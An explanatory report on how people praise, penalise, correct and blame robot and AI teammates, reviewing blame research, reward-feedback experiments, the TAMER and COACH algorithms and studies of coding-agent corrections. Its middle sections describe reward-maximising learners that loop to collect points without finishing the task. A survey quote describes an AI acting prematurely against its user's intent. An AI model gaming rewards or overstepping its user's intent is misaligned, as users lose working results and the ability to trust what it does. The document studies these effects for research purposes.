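# How people correct and blame robot teammates, and what changes as AI nears human-level ability

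## The prediction and the notions in it

People who work alongside robots and AI agents praise them, correct them, call their actions wrong and sometimes hold them at fault. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers study these reactions, often by asking volunteers to judge a machine in a short written story and sometimes by having them work with one. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer predicted that people would find more reasons to blame machines as AI approached human-level intelligence. Their prediction covers several reactions, and measuring one may reveal little about the others.

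Suppose a warehouse robot brings a worker at an assembly bench a tray of 8 mm bolts when she needs 6 mm ones. She can ignore the error and get on with another job, or fetch the right tray herself, though the robot may well repeat the mistake unless its software records the swap. She can also press a thumbs-down button on its screen. This is *evaluative feedback*, a signal of how good or bad an action was that doesn't indicate what the machine should have done. The low score doesn't show whether the problem was the tray, the route or the timing. Or she can type "the 6 mm bolts are on the upper shelf", or take the controls and steer the robot to the right rack. Both of these are *correction*, a signal that shows or states what the machine should have done, or that replaces its action.

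Researchers have run experiments with each kind of signal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and listed what the people in them had to do. In one, the person gave an AI positive or negative feedback on its behaviour in simple games such as bowling and hide-and-seek. In another, the person demonstrated movements to simulated drones and corrected them when necessary. The most common task, in 18 studies, was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. A rejection can work as feedback if the system learns only that the person said no, or as correction if it also learns what she chose instead.

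So far the worker has made no moral judgement. If she thinks the robot should never leave a tray at a bench without scanning its label, she is making a judgement of *wrongness*, which means that the act broke a norm. *Blame* is a judgement that the agent is at fault for an act or outcome, given what it knew, intended and could have prevented. Suppose the robot did scan the label, but someone on the night shift had put 8 mm bolts in a tray marked 6 mm. The robot's delivery still held up her work, so it bears some *causal responsibility*, the extent to which an action brought about an outcome, but she has little ground for blaming it. Stuart and Kneer make the same point by noting that people say they "blame" a traffic jam for making them late without thinking the jam is culpable.

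An act can also be wrong without the person who did it deserving blame. Stuart and Kneer, following the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, note that this might happen in a moral dilemma, where a person might act wrongly whatever she does. *Punishment* is a further step, since it imposes a burden on an agent because of what it did. A supervisor who takes the robot off the shift to penalise it is at least trying to punish it, whereas one who does so to recalibrate the scanner is not, even if the robot is treated the same way in both cases.

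Studies sometimes mix these notions. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then gave each student a randomly assigned rank, either 1st or 68th of 74 players. They measured "attribution to the app" by how strongly students agreed with one statement, that the app "deliberately acted in the given way". This measures perceived intention, which is one part of blame, so a student could agree strongly without finding any fault with the app.

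### The passage of 2021

Near the start of a preprint, before presenting any data, Stuart and Kneer predict that as AI approaches human-level intelligence, "humans will increasingly find reasons to attribute (at least partial) blame ..." to artificial agents. They expect that people with robot teammates will want to give feedback and that corporations will want to offload responsibility. They believe that forward-looking considerations like these motivate at least seven of the twenty action points in AI4People, a 2018 white paper by Luciano Floridi and colleagues. The seven include proposals to assess which tasks nobody should delegate to AI systems and whether civil courts can redress harms from those systems.

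These three claims need different evidence. Testing the claim that blame will grow requires either measurements at different times or a comparison of machines that differ in ability. Stuart and Kneer's own experiment cannot settle that claim because it compared a robot, a person and a company in a single story. The prediction is also worded cautiously. Finding reasons to blame a machine falls short of blaming it, and "at least partial" allows for people to carry most of the fault. Stuart and Kneer do not define human-level intelligence in the passage, and researchers disagree about the term.

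The claim about teammates concerns a motive and does not by itself imply blame. The worker who pressed the thumbs-down button gave feedback without blaming anyone. To connect feedback with blame, Stuart and Kneer need a further claim, made a little earlier in the preprint, that blame will be "an important source of feedback" for machines that deal with people in morally significant ways. This is somewhat plausible, because a blaming remark can convey something that a low score cannot, that the robot had the relevant information and went ahead regardless. But blame does not have to be spoken. On what philosophers call cognitive accounts, it is a judgement that a person may reach dispassionately, and no machine can learn from it if she keeps it to herself. Functional accounts such as Miranda Fricker's fit the feedback claim better, because on Fricker's view the main point of blaming someone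 to their face is to make them feel sorry for what they did. It is much less clear what feeling sorry could mean for a warehouse robot.

For corporations, the question is where a company wants other people to put the blame. A company gains if customers or courts accept that the robot was at fault, whether or not its own managers believe it. The relevant evidence would therefore be what companies say and do after an accident, and whether their audiences accept it. Asking warehouse workers for their sincere opinion of a robot addresses only whether audiences accept the company's account.

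The version that Stuart and Kneer published in October 2021 does not contain the two sentences. It keeps a weaker form of the feedback claim, that some AI systems will receive feedback in ordinary language and that this feedback "will sometimes take the form of blame". It replaces the corporate motive with a general worry that blame might shift from owners, users and designers to the systems themselves, leaving the responsible people less accountable. The prediction is therefore best read as a reason for doing the research, not as one of its findings.

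### Tools and teammates

A conveyor belt also brings parts to a bench, but nobody describes the belt and the worker as a team. Researchers distinguish tools from teammates in two main ways, one of which is agency. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* treats agency, "the capability and authority to act when and how the agent desires", as a necessary characteristic of a teammate and perhaps the most important difference between autonomy and automation. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) avoids the strong word "desires" by requiring instead that the person perceive the machine, at least minimally, as a goal-directed agent.

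The other way is by how much the two parties depend on each other's work. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) looks for shared goals and an agent that does task-work and team-work much as a human member would. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is stricter and reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with an element of social bonding as well. Interdependence also makes blame a practical problem, because a joint effort can fail without any one party being obviously at fault. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* says that when missions fail, someone will need policies for dividing the blame between people and autonomous agents.

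Hughes and Habli doubt that definitions like these are very useful in practice. They ask how a researcher could use a phrase such as "acting as team members" to tell a teammate from a tool, and what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. When they sorted the experiments by features such as leadership and communication, they found five types of team with at least three studies each, and eight studies that matched no other. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in two, while people managed in 20 and advised in four. Much of what researchers know about "AI teammates" therefore comes from studying advisers that a person can overrule, and it may not carry over to a robot that acts first and leaves the person to deal with the result.

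A *robot teammate* is a robot or AI agent that shares a task and its outcome with a person and chooses some of its own actions. An observer can check each of these conditions. A conveyor belt does not qualify because it chooses none of its actions. A chess program playing against someone chooses its moves but does not share an outcome with its opponent. Many real systems will be borderline cases, probably including the navigation app in the treasure hunt. It chose routes, but it became a "teammate" largely because the experimenters introduced it as one.

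### Teams at work in 2026

Among physical robots, the clearest commercial case is Digit, a two-legged machine from Agility Robotics. Since 2024 it has carried totes between stations in a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. KultureGeek's *Digit* (October 2026) reports Agility's own count of more than 100,000 totes, and GXO's plan to bring the robot to two more warehouses in early 2027. In Hughes and Habli's terms, Digit's work looks like sequential interdependence, in which one team member has to act before another can. Digit barely meets the definition because it has a narrow range of choice, repeating the same sequence for hours and stopping for obstacles.

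Humanoid robots do not yet typically work beside people, either. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (September 2026), Agility presents its next model, Digit 5, as the first it has engineered to share a floor with people at scale instead of standing behind fencing, and it expects general availability only by the end of 2027. Catalyst Brands, the company behind JCPenney, has signed an agreement for humanoids from Figure AI to help with sorting and packing in Reno, Nevada, but the companies have not disclosed how many robots are coming or exactly when they will start, according to Fox News' *Are humanoid robots now coming for retail jobs?* (June 2026). Robots in general are far more common. North American warehouses ordered nearly 18,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in PYMNTS's *Warehouses Buy Robots and Hire Workers at Once*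 (2026), though an order count does not show how many of them choose any of their own actions or share a task with anyone.

Software agents are further along. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed Microsoft employees in July and August 2026, and 802 of them answered about AI. They rated how far working with AI had felt like working with a co-worker and not just using a tool. The average was 3.6 on a five-point scale, between "somewhat" and "quite a bit". These are heavy users (555 of the 802 used AI several times a day) at a company that sells the technology, and only about one in ten of the people invited to the wider survey responded, so the figure should not be applied to office workers in general. Some comments describe a machine that chooses its own actions. One respondent wrote that an AI "took action prematurely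 that I didn't intend to take at all" and left the respondent to do damage control.

The same employees resisted treating this kind of co-worker as answerable. Choudhuri and colleagues identified nine qualities that respondents wanted more from human colleagues, such as owning the outcome and sharing credit. In 59% of the written explanations about AI, which is not the same as 59% of respondents, people insisted that accountability had to stay with humans. A worker who wants a human to answer for the result may still fault the AI for what it did. Even so, the finding is some evidence against assuming that people will hold an AI responsible because it feels like a colleague.

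### What people do and what machines deserve

If a survey found that every worker blamed the robot for the wrong bolts, it would show how workers assign blame. Whether the robot deserved the blame would depend on what the robot is like, for instance on whether it can understand a reason or only process a label, and the workers could all be mistaken about that. Stuart and Kneer concede this in the preprint, citing an experiment by Jaime Banks in which people attributed mental states to machines as much as to humans. They note that this does not make those people correct.

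They give three reasons for studying the matter anyway. The first is that a mistaken habit can still have consequences. If blaming machines becomes widespread, it will acquire moral and legal significance, because blame is fundamentally social and public opinion often decides who counts as blameworthy. This is persuasive as a forecast but weaker as an argument about whether robots deserve blame, since a legal system could come to treat them as culpable and be wrong to do so.

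Their second reason is about design, and it does not depend on whether robots deserve blame. An engineer who builds the parts-delivery robot needs to know whether a worker will scold it, correct it or go straight to the supervisor, even if scolding a robot makes no sense.

The last reason concerns analogies other writers have drawn, such as those between autonomous weapons and child soldiers or between AI systems and corporations. Stuart and Kneer pursue the comparison with corporations because people already treat a company as something that can act, intend and deserve blame, although it may lack some of the mental traits that blame seems to require. If people judge a robot much as they judge a company, there is at least a precedent to examine, though it may be a bad one. Stuart and Kneer mention Migle Laukyte's argument that corporations received rights meant for individual humans, and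 that extending those rights to artificial agents would repeat the mistake.

In the published version, Stuart and Kneer also consider the possibility that blaming robots rests on a confusion. People correctly see that a robot pursues a goal. They then infer that it has beliefs and desires, which Stuart and Kneer regard as an error, and judge it morally on that basis. If that account is right, a rise in blaming machines would mean that this mistake was spreading, and the 2021 prediction could come true without any machine having become an appropriate target of blame.

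## Praise and punishment: what people mean by rewarding or penalising a robot

A worker who presses thumbs-down on the parts robot's screen might be trying to discourage it, as a fine discourages speeding. She might be telling it that it got the job wrong, or she might just be annoyed. The button records the same signal in each case. Her meaning matters to engineers because they must decide how the robot's software will use the signal, and a robot that treats a comment as a reward or penalty can learn the wrong job. Her meaning also matters for the 2021 prediction, since Stuart and Kneer expect people to want to give robot teammates feedback.

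### Plus and minus points for a robot dog

*The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008) reports two experiments in which students played a picture game, each with a partner. The student and the partner both named or counted objects on a screen, and every correct answer added to the team's score. The student could give the partner plus points for a correct answer, give it minus points for a mistake, or do nothing. Each partner made errors on 20% of the tasks in one trial and 40% in another.

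Twelve students took part in the initial experiment. Their partners were supposedly a human, a computer and three robots, all playing from other cities. The students saw the robots only in photographs: Sony's robot dog AIBO, a visibly mechanical humanoid called Tron-X, and PKD, an android with a lifelike face. Every partner received both praise and punishment, and the overall tests showed no significant differences between partners. Comparisons of individual pairs give at most hints of a difference. At the lower error rate, students punished AIBO less often than the computer (p = .020) or the human (p = .039), and some said it was too cute to punish. Neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold as the number of comparisons grows and would require p to be below .005 for the ten possible pairs of partners.

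The larger experiment had 25 students and only two kinds of partner, a human and AIBO. Twelve students sat back to back with their partner in the same room, where they could hear AIBO's motors, and the other 13 played with a partner in another room. Students praised AIBO more often than the human (p = .014) and punished the two about equally. They were also more satisfied with AIBO's performance, although both partners made errors at the same rates. Students underestimated how often they had praised AIBO compared with the human, so they seem not to have noticed the difference in their own behaviour. Having the robot in the room made no detectable difference.

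Bartneck and his co-authors think the students expected little of AIBO and were pleasantly surprised. They therefore suggest that robots that learn from their users should give more weight to praise than to punishment. The result could equally support the opposite advice. If people praise a robot partly because they expected it to do badly, their praise is a weaker sign of how well it did than their penalties are.

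Error rate did not change how often students penalised an error when one occurred. The experimenters divided the number of punishments by the number of chances to punish, so a partner that made more errors could still have collected more minus points. In a trial of 20 tasks, a 20% error rate gives four errors and a 40% rate gives eight. A student who penalised half of them would give two penalties in the first case and four in the second, but the measure would be 0.5 both times.

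### What 25 people can support

Only five of the 25 students said afterwards that they believed they had played with a real robot. In the 12-person experiment, one said so and two were unsure. Bartneck and colleagues point out that asking people whether they "really believed" something invites doubt, so more of them may have believed it during the game. Sixteen thought AIBO could do the task, though it could not. The extra praise might show that people respond socially to a robot even when they doubt it is playing, or equally that the students went along with the experimenters' story.

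The statistics are also inconclusive. The experimenters tested four outcomes, which were how often students praised, how often they punished, and how many points they gave each time for each. Correcting for four tests would put the significance threshold at .0125, which the praise result narrowly misses. "Punished equally" means only that the test found no difference. With 25 people each playing with both partners, such a test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and a much smaller chance of detecting a modest one. Two earlier papers, *Use of Praise and Punishment in Human-Robot Collaborative Teams* (2006) and *Well done, Robot!* (2006), don't add independent support because they report the same 12 and the same 25 students.

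The experiments support the claim that people will both praise and penalise a machine partner when given a way to do so, and that they may praise a robot dog more generously than a person. They cannot establish how people treat robots in general, and they show very little about blame. A minus point might express a judgement of fault, but the game also kept a separate tally of each player's plus and minus points and named an individual winner, so a student could give a partner minus points simply to beat it.

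The experimenters also didn't tell students whether the points would affect how the partner played. A better test of what people mean by a reward would give them a learner that visibly changes, or appears to, and would give them a reason to care what it learns.

### A payment or a comment

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychologists have often assumed that rewards and punishments from other people work like those from the physical world. A child who burns a finger avoids the stove, and a child who gets a sticker for using the toilet uses it again to get another. On this account, evaluative feedback is *reinforcement*, a quantity the learner tries to maximise. Alternatively, feedback could be *communication*. The sticker is then a sign that the parents want the child to use the toilet, and the child could learn this without caring much for stickers.

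Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, turned the two accounts into two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner estimates, for each action *a* it could take in a situation *s*, the total feedback it can expect:

Q(s,a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback on this action, f₁ the feedback on the next, and so on, assuming the learner chooses as well as it can after this action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less. The learner takes whichever action has the highest Q.

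The other learner, which Ho and colleagues call action-signalling, compares every behaviour the teacher might be trying to teach and uses Bayes' rule to work out which best explains the feedback so far, without ever adding the feedback up. If the teacher rewarded a left turn, behaviours that include that turn become more probable. The learner then follows the most probable behaviours.

The two learners end up doing the same thing when there is a single choice, such as which of two buttons to press, but they can behave differently when a job takes several steps. Suppose the parts robot has to move three steps along an aisle from the rack to the bench. The worker gives it +1 for each step towards the bench and −0.5 for each step back, so going straight to the bench earns 3 points. But a robot standing one step short of the bench can step back, losing 0.5, then step forward again, gaining 1.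 Each loop earns 0.5, and the robot can keep looping until someone stops it. Ten loops add 5 points without getting the bolts to the worker.

Discounting future rewards can stop the robot from looping, but only if the discount is steep. From the last step before the bench, finishing is worth 1, while looping for ever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, looping is worth about 2.1, so the robot loops. Below a γ of about 0.82, it delivers the tray. The worker could also fix the problem by deducting a full point for a step back, or by rewarding only the delivery. An action-signalling robot needs neither fix. It takes +1 to mean that the step was right and −0.5 to mean that it was wrong, so once it has worked out the route, it has no reason to go back and forth.

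Engineers call a loop like this a *positive reward cycle*. Researchers can use it to find out what people are doing when they hand out rewards. If people's feedback contains many such cycles, it isn't suitable for a learner that maximises reward, whatever those people intended.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

An early sign that people use rewards as messages came from a video game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the Q values above by trial and error. Players could use the mouse to send her any score from −1 to +1. The instructions allowed them to give feedback but not to tell her what to do. All but one succeeded in teaching her.

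Many players tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. They could click on an object, such as a spoon, to give it a score. If these scores had been ordinary feedback, they would have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for eight players, more than half were not. And 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes no sense as praise for anything she had done. They seem to have meant "pick this up next", which is closer to correction than to evaluation. The interface had no way to send that kind of message, and the algorithm applied every score to the state of the whole kitchen, so it couldn't use the guidance. Several players noticed that the object scores "didn't seem to work" and stopped using them.

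Players also gave more praise than punishment. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most players leaned that way even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage her, or may have given up on negative scores because she did not visibly react to them. The study had no human learner for comparison, so it can't show that people are kinder to robots than to other people. People also don't always score this positively. When Ho and colleagues later had people score every possible move on a small map, good and bad, the average score was almost exactly zero.

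Players gave more and more feedback through at least the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and her colleagues had expected it to fall off as people got used to the task. In interviews, players said they came to realise that their scores were helping, even when Sophie did not respond at once. This suggests that people's willingness to give feedback depends partly on seeing it work. The sample was small, and a software fault cut four players' sessions short. Players rated their machine-learning experience at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so some were not novices.

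### Dogs that would rather not go home

Ho and colleagues designed a task in which positive reward cycles would be easy to spot. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) described two experiments, and the 2019 article reported them again with several new ones. Participants had to teach a virtual dog on a nine-tile map to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each move, they set a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

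In the simplest version, 39 people judged 24 different dogs, each making a single move. For 36 of the 39, a reward-maximising dog given that person's full set of answers would have gained by walking at least one loop. This calculation allowed for what each participant thought a dog would accept, for instance whether two scoldings followed by three praises was better than nothing. One six-step loop went most of the way along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Each step could score between −1 and +1, and the loop's total averaged +1.20.

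Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people to check whether the mixed slider could have pushed people towards communicating, since praise is by nature a message and a shock is not. Half could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half could give only scolding or praise. The type of feedback made almost no difference, with 36 of 40 people producing a loop that earned net reward on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one. *Punishment*, a study of penalties between people, similarly found that participants expected a punishment that conveyed a message but took nothing from its target to work as well as one that imposed a loss. If people carry that expectation over to machines, a worker might see nothing odd in giving minus points to a robot that has no use for points.

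Teaching usually lasts longer than one move, and a good trainer might withdraw treats as the dog learns. So 37 people taught a single dog over eight game days, and the researchers secretly programmed it to improve regardless of the feedback. People cut their rewards, but on the last day the six-step loop still earned +0.67 on average. With a new group of 41 people and a longer run of perfect performance, the loop's average value fell to +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though people still rewarded the steps along the way. This drop is the weakest point in the case for communication, because someone managing incentives would also withdraw rewards.

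The most telling experiments used dogs that really learned. In each of three versions, 180 people each taught one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling. One version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. People reliably taught the action-signalling learners the whole route. The reward-maximising learners mostly learned to stay on the path and then walked up and down it, collecting praise. The task was not too hard, because a simulated teacher that saved its big reward for reaching the goal could train all six algorithms. People whose dog was looping did not cut their rewards any more than people whose dog was doing well.

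Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as communication. People may instead intend to reinforce and be bad at it. Even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create reward cycles by accident, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 article, so failing to foresee a loop is weak evidence about what someone meant. People's persistence once the dog began looping is better evidence, although a confused teacher might also persist, not knowing why the dog would not go in.

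The label "communication" also covers more than one way of giving feedback. When the researchers grouped the 39 sets of answers in the single-move experiment, 15 people did roughly what the communication account predicts, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither account had predicted. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson.

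Ordinary people's rewards taught one kind of learner and misled the other, and for engineers this result matters more than the argument over intentions. It is less certain that the result holds for robot teammates, because none of the learners was a robot, even in the story. The researchers chose dogs partly because people know dogs and mostly don't know robots. People might well be less inclined to use rewards as messages to a machine than to a dog, although Sophie's players, who did think they were teaching a robot, also used them that way.

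### Algorithms that take feedback as a comment

By the time of these experiments, some engineers had stopped treating human feedback as an ordinary reward. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the score a person would give each action and picks the action with the highest predicted score. It ignores later scores, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) went further and treated feedback as discrete signals whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. If a trainer scolds every mistake but rarely praises, silence probably means that the action was fine.

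Both approaches assume that a given action in a given situation deserves the same feedback whatever the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback does depend on the learner's usual behaviour. Participants were told that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing green tiles. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which was safe but slow. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. They apparently scored the step against what they had come to expect of the dog.

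Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves much like this, called the *advantage function*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In this formula, Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action *a* now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is how much better or worse action *a* is than the learner's usual behaviour.

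Suppose the parts robot can reach the bench by three routes worth 2, 5 and 8 points. If it nearly always takes the worst route, V is about 2, and trying the middle route has an advantage of +3. Once it settles on the best route, V is about 8, and the middle route has an advantage of −3. A worker whose feedback followed the advantage would first praise the middle route and later complain about it, without contradicting herself. She would also gradually stop praising the best route, because its advantage shrinks to 8 − 8 = 0 as the robot makes it a habit. This is another possible explanation for the tapering rewards in the dog experiments. It may also explain why Sophie's players did not taper their rewards, since she improved late and in jumps.

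People's scores match the advantage only approximately. A dog that has always taken the alright route and takes it again is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people scored it at −18.3. Going by advantage, a dog that drops from good to alright should get a lower score than one that was alright all along, but the study found no significant difference. People seem to compare the action with the goal as well as with the learner's past.

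MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It modifies a standard design, the *actor-critic*, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the person's feedback in its place. After each action it adjusts the numbers θ that control the robot's behaviour:

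Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

In this update, π(s,a) is the probability that the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which changing θ makes that action more likely. The person's feedback is *f*, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π stops the robot from favouring an action merely because it already takes that action often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method settles on a behaviour that no small change would improve. Real people's feedback only roughly follows the advantage, so this guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

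In the aisle, this robot would eventually deliver the bolts. Every +1 makes stepping forward more likely and every −0.5 makes stepping back less likely, and the update doesn't add up the points a loop would earn.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and a trainer scored it +1, +4 or −1 with a Wii games controller. Because people take a moment to react, the software applied each score to what the robot had been doing about a fifth of a second earlier. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes.

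With TAMER, the same robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. TAMER treats each score as an estimate of what the action is worth. If a burst of clicks has taught it that staying put is worth 5, a single positive click worth 1 lowers the estimate. In one demonstration, the trainer rewarded the robot for staying still, and it immediately drove forward. Under COACH, any positive score strengthens the behaviour.

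TAMER and COACH are now mainly of historical interest, and the TurtleBot trials were more a demonstration than an experiment. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and used techniques borrowed from professional animal trainers. The researchers had also hand-built the image features around a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. A warehouse worker would have neither the training nor the tidy surroundings, so the trials don't show how well her thumbs-downs would teach the parts robot.

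## Correction: showing or telling a machine what it should have done

A correction usually carries more information than a score, but it takes more effort because the person has to know the right answer and take the time to give it. Suppose the 6 mm bolts could be in any of eight bins, and a robot brings a tray from the wrong one. A thumbs-down leaves seven possible bins, while a worker who says "they're in bin five" leaves only one.

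A correction can still be ambiguous. For example, a worker might tell a robot where the bolts are without saying whether they are always there or only there this week.

Counting corrections is a poor way to measure blame. A worker may correct a robot that isn't at fault, because she gave a vague order or changed her mind. She may also blame a robot bitterly but never correct it, because she has decided that correcting it isn't worth the trouble.

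### From a push to an edit

People can correct a physical robot by pushing its arm while it moves, or by taking over the controls and finishing the movement. A push shows roughly which way the arm should have gone, while a takeover gives a complete example of what to do from that point on. Speech is less precise about movement, but it can include a reason ("keep it low, the mug might break"), which would help the robot in situations the speaker never mentioned.

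People correct software agents mostly by typing. They interrupt the agent mid-task, write a follow-up message once it has finished, or edit its output themselves. An interruption alone shows only that something is wrong, so it is closer to a low score than to a correction until the person adds an instruction. When people edit the output, they produce exactly the right result, but the agent can learn from it only if some software compares the edited version with the original.

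### When people bother

People seem to put less effort into clearing up misunderstandings when they think they are dealing with a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people converse with the chatbot Cleverbot and studied *repairs*, attempts to fix a misunderstanding, such as "no, I meant your other brother". Some participants read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. Others sat facing a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud, an arrangement known as an *echoborg*. In both groups, some participants knew a chatbot was producing the words and the rest assumed they were talking to a person.

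Participants were less likely to attempt a repair when they used the text screen or when they knew the words came from a chatbot. They tried hardest when they faced a person they believed was speaking freely. The article's abstract reports that both the body and the belief had an effect. It is a better guide than the summary for general readers by LSE, the researchers' university, which says that only the belief mattered.

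The experiment only partly supports the idea that people will correct machines more as the machines come to seem more human. Its participants either knew about the chatbot or took it for a person, whereas someone working beside a humanoid robot knows that it is a robot. The closest match is the group who faced a human body while knowing that a machine supplied the words, and the effect of the body is some evidence that a human appearance matters by itself. Repairs are also broader than corrections, since asking "what do you mean?" can repair a misunderstanding without telling the other party what it should have said.

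People may have made less effort with a program than with a person because they felt that only a person deserved an explanation, or because they expected the program not to understand. If the second reason is right, a machine that responds well to corrections should receive plenty of them, however mechanical it seems. The people who taught the simulated robot Sophie to bake gave more feedback once they saw that their feedback was helping, which fits the second reason.

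Records from coding agents, which write and run code on request, also fit this pattern. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions, found that users interrupted the agent Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were using it. They pushed back much more often after it had finished, following roughly 46% of prompts. Even people who left all the code-writing to the agent pushed back at about this rate. These users knew the agent was software, but they still corrected it when the work mattered to them and the agent could respond. The data include no human programmers for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would correct a colleague more.

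People also correct agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own product Claude Code, reports that users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have less need to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. An interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of someone's willingness to correct an agent, because it leaves out what they do before and after the agent acts.

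People interrupt agents for a mix of reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements partway through. The user may well have forgotten to mention the missing context, so even the largest group combines the agent's mistakes with the user's.

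In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers said they stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. About 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Evidence on how often agents ask is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but *SWE-chat* found the reverse, with the agent asking in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns.

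### Errors that people fix without a word

All of these figures leave out people who fix the problem without saying anything. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for cases where an agent departed from what its user wanted, but could detect them only when the user corrected the agent. Errors that developers worked around without comment were not in the logs. The undercount is probably largest for small implementation mistakes, which developers can often fix in the editor faster than they can describe. The users had also chosen to log their sessions publicly, so they may be unusually engaged with their tools.

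Silent fixing is probably at least as hard to see in a warehouse as in coding. A coding agent keeps a record of the conversation, and a later version of the file may reveal the edit. But if a warehouse worker swaps a wrong tray for the right one, the robot's log may still show a successful delivery. To count such repairs, someone would have to watch the bench or compare what the robot delivered with what the worker used. Otherwise, the supervisor might conclude that the robot rarely makes mistakes, and its engineers would have no reason to change it.

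Uncorrected errors also make trends in corrections difficult to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. There may have been less to correct, but people might also become more willing to correct each error even as the total falls. If a worker corrects five of the 20 errors a robot makes in a week, and later four of the eight its replacement makes, she makes fewer corrections but the share of errors she corrects rises from a quarter to half. To find out whether people correct more humanlike machines more readily, researchers would have to give each machine the same errors and count the ones that people let pass.

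### What a push can teach

For a long time, most robots learned nothing from a push. Under *impedance control*, a standard method, the arm behaves as though a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to that path when they let go. This makes the arm safer to work beside, but a person who wants it to carry a mug closer to the table has to keep pressing it down for the whole movement.

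In the 2017 conference paper *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed treating a person's push on a robot as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot chooses the path with the lowest cost. Engineers pick a few *features* of a path, such as its height above the table, and give each one a weight. To calculate a path's cost, the robot adds up each feature over the whole path, multiplies each total by its weight, and sums the results. If the robot carries a mug too high, the weight on height is probably too low.

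When someone pushes the arm, the software first estimates the path that the person had in mind, by bending the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths and adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × (feature total of the corrected path − feature total of the robot's path)

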